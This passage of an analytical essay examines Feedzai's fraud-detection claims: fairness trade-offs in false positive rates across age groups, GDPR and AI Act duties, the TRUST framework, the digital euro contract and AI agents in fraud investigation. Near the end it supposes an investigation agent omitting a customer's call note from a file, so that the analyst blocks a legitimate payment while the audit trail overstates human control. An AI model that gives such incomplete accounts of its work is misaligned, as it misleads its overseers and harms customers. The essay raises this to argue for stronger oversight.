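The rates of 1% and 3%, which looked so unfair, meet the second definition exactly. Equal rates of 2% break it, since a flagged younger person is now much more likely to be honest than a flagged older one. The reason is a simple identity, in which s stands for the share of flags that are fraud:

false positive rate = recall × (frauds ÷ honest applicants) × (1 − s) ÷ s

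If recall and s are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as the number of frauds per honest applicant, here one to three. A perfect model would be an exception because it would flag no honest people. A bank could also equalise the false positive rates and s by letting recall differ, but it would then catch only a third as large a share of the fraud in the older group as in the other group. Fraudsters who noticed would apply with older people's identities.

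There is a good case for Feedzai's choice of equal false positive rates. Fraudsters often use stolen identities, so a high fraud rate among applications in older people's names does not necessarily mean that older people commit more fraud, and an honest applicant of 70 should not face a higher risk of refusal because of it. In Banking Reinvented's *How fragmented banking systems became fraud's best weapon, with Feedzai’s Pedro Bizarro*, Bizarro describes fairness as an engineering decision that belongs at the start of the build. Engineers can close whichever gap the bank selects, but which gap matters most is a moral question that better training methods do not answer. The "false choice" slogan is therefore about right on how much a bank gives up for moderate improvements on one measure, but wrong if the bank takes it to mean that it has nothing left to choose.

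### What EU law requires

Feedzai also says banks need responsible AI for legal reasons. In the 2023 post, it wrote that decisions must be explainable to regulators, managers "and even consumers", and warned of possible litigation over bias. EU law supports the point about explanations and human review better than the point about fairness.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

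Refusing someone a bank account very probably counts as a significant effect, since the regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Declining a card payment often will not count as one. The recitals also list fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, so banks may have more freedom in fraud monitoring than in lending.

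In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. If courts apply that reasoning to fraud scores, a bank could not avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every refusal without properly examining it. This gives legal backing to the human review Sebastião had described since 2016, and goes further than he did by letting customers ask for it.

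The AI Act offers much less support. The European Union's *Regulamento UE 2024 1689 do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho* (2024), as the Act is called in Portuguese, sets uniform duties for those who supply and use AI across the single market. Among permitted uses, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose developers must check their data for bias and design for human oversight. Annex III, point 5(b), classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. The Act gives people affected by most Annex III systems a right to an explanation, but because of this exemption, the right does not cover someone whom a bank refuses on a fraud score alone. A bank that also used that score to set a credit limit could hardly rely on the exemption.

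The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply these duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest. The dates make little difference for a model that only detects fraud, because point 5(b) does not cover it.

The closest legal support for treating age groups equally is the 2014 Payment Accounts Directive, which Cruz and colleagues cite for the right to a bank account. It forbids banks to discriminate by age, among other grounds, against people applying for a payment account. A bank could argue that unequal false positive rates are an unavoidable side effect of stopping fraud, but that defence is weaker if a method like FairGBM could have narrowed the gap with almost no loss in detection performance.

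## 2025 and 2026: trust as a competitive advantage, and the arrival of AI agents

By 2025 Sebastião was making a bigger claim for responsible AI: that it helps companies innovate. He made it around HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas, where he interviewed former US vice president Kamala Harris on 9 March 2025. HumanX's *Center Stage Recaps* names him as moderator and summarises Harris's side of the conversation. She said that 70% of Americans did not trust AI, that Congress had yet to take significant action, and that AI needed international rules like those for the sea and for space.

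Feedzai sponsored that opening session (HumanX, 2025) and launched its TRUST Framework, a five-part guide to responsible AI, at the conference the same day. Harris spoke about public policy rather than fraud software, but the sponsorship put Feedzai's name next to hers when the company had a framework to promote.

Accounts of the conference include little of what Sebastião said. In a press release before the event, Feedzai (2025) quoted him as saying "AI developers need strong policy frameworks, and policymakers need innovators". He was asking for rules as well as good intentions but did not say which rules.

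### The argument from trust

He set out his case in a signed post of 28 March, *The Future of AI Depends on Trust* (Sebastião, 2025). Two of its most memorable phrases come from Harris, and he credits her with both. She wanted the people who build AI to act as its "stewards", and she called it a "false choice" to suggest that society can have either safety or innovation. (Feedzai had used the same phrase since 2021 about fairness and fraud detection.) The argument around them is his own:

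1. People will not adopt AI that they do not trust.
2. Companies must earn that trust by designing their systems to be transparent, fair and accountable from the start.
3. Responsible design therefore drives innovation and does not hold it back.

The first premise is too strong as it stands. HumanX's report on the opening noted that most Americans distrusted AI while its uses kept multiplying, and more than a billion people worldwide now use it. This shows that widespread distrust is compatible with very fast adoption. It doesn't refute Sebastião outright, because someone can distrust AI in general and still trust a chatbot with a recipe.

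A weaker and more plausible premise is that distrust keeps people from using AI where they have a lot to lose, such as with their savings. A figure in Bizarro's slides on the TRUST Framework seems to support this. He writes that 75% of American and British consumers "would not purchase" from organisations they do not trust with their personal data. But the title of the research, which he gives on the same slide, describes them only as "not comfortable purchasing" from such brands. People often buy from companies they are uneasy about.

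Even the weaker premise has limited force in banking, because customers don't choose the fraud model, and most probably don't know which company supplies it. A customer frustrated by several blocked payments can switch banks, but the new bank may use the same supplier. To make a sale, Feedzai needs the trust of the bank's managers, and behind them its auditors and regulators. They have good reasons to want explanations and reliable service, but less reason to worry about an honest applicant the model turned away, since that person never became a customer.

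The second premise also needs qualifying, since people may come to trust a technology by using it. At HumanX, Harris mentioned the electrification of America and Representative Jay Obernolte the early internet, both of which once frightened people and later became ordinary. HumanX took these as evidence that understanding brings acceptance, but they fit at least as well with people adopting a technology first and trusting it afterwards. Trust can also be undeserved. The fraud analysts in the 2022 experiment felt surer of their decisions when they saw explanations, but their decisions were no better.

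The conclusion follows only if buyers can distinguish a responsible system from one that merely looks responsible. Sebastião's post promotes a project that might help, the Responsible AI Landscape (RAIL), a map of companies that build AI in a fair and safe way. HumanX introduced it, and Feedzai was an early contributor. But one of the two groups of companies that Feedzai added had taken part in the HumanX conference, which Feedzai treated as engaging with the call for responsible AI. Attendance is very weak evidence of how responsible a company's models are. Sebastião did describe the map as the start of a conversation, with no final list and no owner.

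Bizarro states the idea of trust as a competitive advantage most clearly. In Feedzai's launch announcement (2025), he said that AI was becoming "increasingly commoditized", so companies also had to differentiate themselves through responsibility and ethics. He was blunter in his slides ("AI is commodity. TRUST is king"), where he reported that costs had fallen 150-fold in two years on Feedzai's own benchmarks. If every vendor can obtain a good model cheaply, it makes sense to compete on something else. But responsibility is only an advantage while competitors lack it, and Feedzai publishes its framework for anyone to use. If the whole industry reached the higher standard Sebastião wants, customers would benefit, but Feedzai would need another selling point.

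### Five pillars, several wordings

Feedzai launched the framework for generative AI but now presents it as a guide for decision-making systems in general. Each letter of TRUST stands for a pillar. A transparent system explains its decisions, discloses that it is AI and lets users adjust its results. A robust one keeps working when conditions change. An unbiased one treats groups equally and undergoes regular reviews. The security pillar covers privacy, protection against attacks and reliable access. Under the last pillar, developers must test at every stage and should save energy and money.

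Feedzai has since changed two of the names:

| Letter | Launch, March 2025 | Bizarro's slides, September 2025 version | Website, October 2025 | Website, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transparent | Transparent | Transparent | Transparent |
| R | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust (includes security) |
| U | Unbiased | Universal | Unbiased | Universal |
| S | Safe & Secure | Secure | Secure | Sustainable |
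| T | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

Changing the U in TRUST from "Unbiased" to "Universal" made less difference than it seems. In the October 2025 version of Feedzai's *Introducing the TRUST Framework for Responsible AI*, "Unbiased" meant mitigating bias and performing consistently across groups. By September 2026 the company was using almost the same wording to define "Universal". Bizarro's slides give the pillar a wider scope, including access for people with disabilities. Still, "universal" is vaguer than "unbiased", which describes a result that a bank can be shown to have missed.

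The change to the S matters more. The 2025 definition of security mentioned privacy and user consent. Under the "Robust" pillar in the September 2026 version of Feedzai's page, a system need only handle sensitive information "responsibly" and resist internal and external threats. The word "consent" no longer appears in the summary. The new "Sustainable" pillar covers environmental resources and disproportionate risks to society, which are worthwhile aims but further from a bank customer's immediate concerns. Any company that claims to follow TRUST should say which version it means.

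Feedzai also does not name anyone outside the company who checks such a claim. Organisations assess themselves, using 25 yes-or-no questions in Bizarro's slides, five for each pillar. One question is whether they conduct regular bias audits. A bank could truthfully answer yes while its model refused honest older applicants three times as often as younger ones, because the question sets no limit on what the audit may find. None of the 25 questions is about whether a refused customer can contest the decision. The closest is whether "users" can understand AI outcomes and, "where appropriate", influence them, but in a bank the user is usually an employee.

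The slides recommend independent evaluations, and Feedzai undergoes three every year. But these follow PCI DSS, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, standards that deal mainly with the security of data and services. A company can pass all three even if its model treats older customers badly. The questionnaire is still useful to a team that wants to find its own weaknesses. Before the questions begin, Bizarro asks whether the problem needs AI at all, an unusual question for an AI vendor. But a buyer using the questionnaire to compare two suppliers would learn mainly what each supplier says about itself.

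### "Build it like it's going to be subpoenaed"

Sebastião presented the framework's principles at Money20/20 Asia in 2025 with Michael Araneta, who leads banking at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Money20/20's *Five Principles to Build Trustworthy Finance w/ Feedzai CEO Nuno Sebastiao* describes the session as covering bias, explainability and "auditable frameworks". In August, Sebastião and Bizarro gave Deeptech Times a joint interview on new threats and regulation, according to Feedzai (2025).

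Sebastião gave his fullest remarks of the year to Victor Ng of CybersecAsia after SuperAI, a conference in Singapore. In *Redefining the frontlines of digital defense* (Ng, 2025), he said that "in finance, opacity is a liability", and that a bank that cannot justify blocking someone's account risks a bad customer experience and "regulatory trouble". He advised banks not to deploy a system that cannot explain its decisions, and to build AI "like it's going to be subpoenaed".

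These are the compliance and customer-experience arguments of his 2017 article in stronger language. The subpoena is a good test because it implies that the bank must record its reasons when it makes a decision and keep them in a form that a hostile lawyer could examine. It would expose a weakness in many explanation tools, which can give different reasons for the same score. But it only tests whether the bank can defend itself, and most people whose payment fails never go to court. Sebastião ended by saying that AI has to be "defensible", which is a lower standard than being right, because a bank may have an excellent record of a wrong decision.

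He also returned to bias, telling Ng that it "creeps in silently" and that banks need tools that detect it "before regulators do". He wanted banks to work on fairness continuously rather than rely on one-off audits. This is sound advice, since a model's errors can shift as customers and fraudsters change. But his reason was again the bank's exposure, and EU law puts less pressure on banks over bias in fraud models than his warning suggests.

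His view of human oversight had changed more. In 2016 he wanted explanations because people still had to look at the payments. Now he described "reviewing transactions and triaging alerts" as the "grunt work" that AI would take over, leaving analysts with complex investigations and strategic decisions. When Ng asked whether AI would replace fraud teams, Sebastião answered that it was "upgrading them", although nearly half the fraud professionals in Feedzai's own survey feared for their jobs. A bank may give its analysts more interesting work and also need fewer of them. For customers, the important change is that software would determine which alerts an analyst sees.

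### When the customer approves the payment

Sebastião's other theme of 2025 was fraud that tricks people into sending the money themselves. In *Nuno Sebastião, CEO of Feedzai, on completely rethinking fraud management*, an episode of Peter Renton's podcast Fintech One-on-One, he described people as the "weakest link in the chain", according to Renton's notes. He argued that banks must understand what the customer intends as well as detect fraudulent activity. That November, he returned to deepfakes and organised "fraud factories" in *Deepfakes, fraud factories, and the future of banking* (2025), an episode of Backbase's Banking Reinvented.

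A thief with a stolen card often reveals himself by using an unfamiliar device or location. In a scam, the customer makes the payment with their own device and password, as Feedzai pointed out in Finance Middle East's *Why fighting fraud today requires rethinking the role of technology*. Feedzai (2025) also noted that victims often validate the fraudulent payment themselves when it launched a tool called ScamAlert two days after the Harris interview.

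This makes false positives harder to resolve. When a bank wrongly blocks a card payment because it suspects theft, it can ask the customer whether she made the payment and then release it. If it suspects a scam, her confirmation doesn't rule one out, because a victim would also say yes. The bank must either override her decision about her own money or let her make what may be a ruinous mistake. To judge her intent, it will also want to know more about her, such as whether she is on the phone or hesitating over the form, so better protection may mean less privacy.

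The case for explaining the decision to the customer is strong here, though Sebastião's earlier accounts largely leave it out. A specific warning, such as that the account she is about to pay was opened yesterday, gives her a fact to weigh against the caller's story. In the Finance Middle East article, Feedzai recommends "contextual warnings, not generic blocks" and wants customers to control their own risk settings. That control respects their judgement, but a fraudster who can talk a customer into a transfer may also be able to talk her into lowering her settings first. A delay before such changes take effect would help.

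### A supplier that banks depend on

Renton's notes also list what it means for Feedzai to be a "critically systemic vendor" for banks. That status is an achievement, but it is also a risk, because when many banks use one supplier, the same fault can affect all of them at once. If one bank refuses an honest customer, the next may then refuse her too, so competition between banks no longer protects her. A bank that would need years to replace its fraud system is also in a weak position to demand better explanations from its supplier.

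The digital euro, the electronic cash that the European Central Bank (ECB) plans to issue, would extend this dependence to a public currency. In his post on the contract, Sebastião promised fraud scores "on every transaction". The award notice (ECB, 2025) covers only online transactions, but the plans also include small offline payments. The payment providers' own controls and a second-ranked supplier held in reserve limit the damage that one faulty model could do, but an individual bank would have no say in who produces the central score.

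He wrote that he was most excited by the chance to bring more people into the financial system. He said the digital euro would be safer and simpler for people without bank accounts, and would carry "the same promise as cash". But no one assigns a risk score to a person paying with cash. If a payment provider declines an online digital euro payment because of a high score, the customer loses part of that promise, and someone with no bank account or card has the fewest other ways to pay. As in his interview with Citi, he does not mention the risk of wrongful refusals.

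He also assured Feedzai's other clients that, despite "full data segregation", "the learnings will benefit our entire customer community". These promises are compatible if he means that engineers will get better at running large systems. But if he means that Feedzai will use models or patterns derived from digital euro payments elsewhere, segregating the raw data would not settle the privacy question, and the ECB would need to decide what the company may reuse. It has time to do so. A European Parliament committee approved draft rules on 23 June 2026, and The Paypers' *Digital euro clears key EU parliamentary hurdle* (2026) reports that the ECB plans a pilot from the second half of 2027 and a full launch in 2029.

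### AI agents on both sides of the counter

Trust was still Sebastião's theme in September 2026, when he opened Feedzai's London conference. Feedzai's programme, *Fusion Sessions*, listed remarks on why trust is "the core ingredient for success". By then the company was selling AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. On 24 September it announced Farol, an agent for fraud investigation. Feedzai (2026) said that Farol brings "autonomous reasoning" into the software fraud teams already use and cuts investigation times. The German trade article *KI-Agent Farol greift Bank-IT-Teams bei der Betrugsbekämpfung unter die Arme* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) attributed the claim of faster investigations to the company.

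In Feedzai's *What Agentic AI Actually Changes in Fraud Prevention* (August 2026), Sebastião's colleague Tejal Kaur gives the fullest argument about how banks should govern such agents. She expects capable agents to become a commodity, as Bizarro expected of AI in general. She argues that banks will distinguish themselves by being able to prove what an agent did, why, on whose authority, and which human is accountable. She predicts that the first major regulatory action over agents in fraud work will target a bank that could not prove these things, rather than one whose agent made a bad decision.

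In Kaur's division of labour, agents gather evidence, sort alerts, draft reports and test new rules, while people make the important decisions. If an agent prepared every file and cut its review from five minutes to one, the 483 hours in the earlier invented example would fall to about 97.

But the analyst would then be judging a file the agent had put together. Suppose a customer rang the bank last week to say she was about to buy a car, and the agent leaves out the note of that call. The analyst sees a large payment to a stranger and blocks it. The audit trail correctly records that a named employee made the decision, but gives a misleading impression of how much control that employee had. Having an analyst sign off is therefore not enough for human oversight. Analysts also need time to open the original records, and the bank should regularly have someone investigate a sample of cases without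 the agent and compare the results.

Kaur also warns of "agent sprawl", in which a bank accumulates dozens of automations that are each defensible but nobody can govern together. Her remedy is to run them all, including agents the bank has built itself, through a single layer with one set of permissions and one audit trail. This would make it much easier to reconstruct what the agents did. But Feedzai sells such a layer, and a bank that adopted it would depend on Feedzai for evidence about every agent, including Feedzai's own. The bank could reduce that conflict of interest by keeping its own copy of the logs.

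Customers are starting to use agents too. When software logs in to an account, the bank may have to work out whether the owner or a criminal sent it. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey by the security company Darwinium in which 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. Feedzai responded on 12 November with tools for spotting agents, which it announced in *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (Feedzai, 2026).

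Kaur recognises that detection solves only part of the problem. The bank also needs to know what the customer has allowed the agent to do. If a customer has authorised an agent to pay her electricity bill up to €200 and it tries to send €900 to a new account, the bank can refuse without a fraud score because the payment exceeds the permission. A harder case is an agent that pays a convincing fake bill for €180. The payment is within the limit, and the customer approved the arrangement without seeing the payment.

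Kaur wants banks to define the chain of responsibility between the agent's owner, its developer and the bank before anything goes wrong, but she doesn't say who should bear the loss. The broker Robinhood already leaves that risk with the customer, though it keeps the money in its agent accounts separate, sets limits and provides a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.
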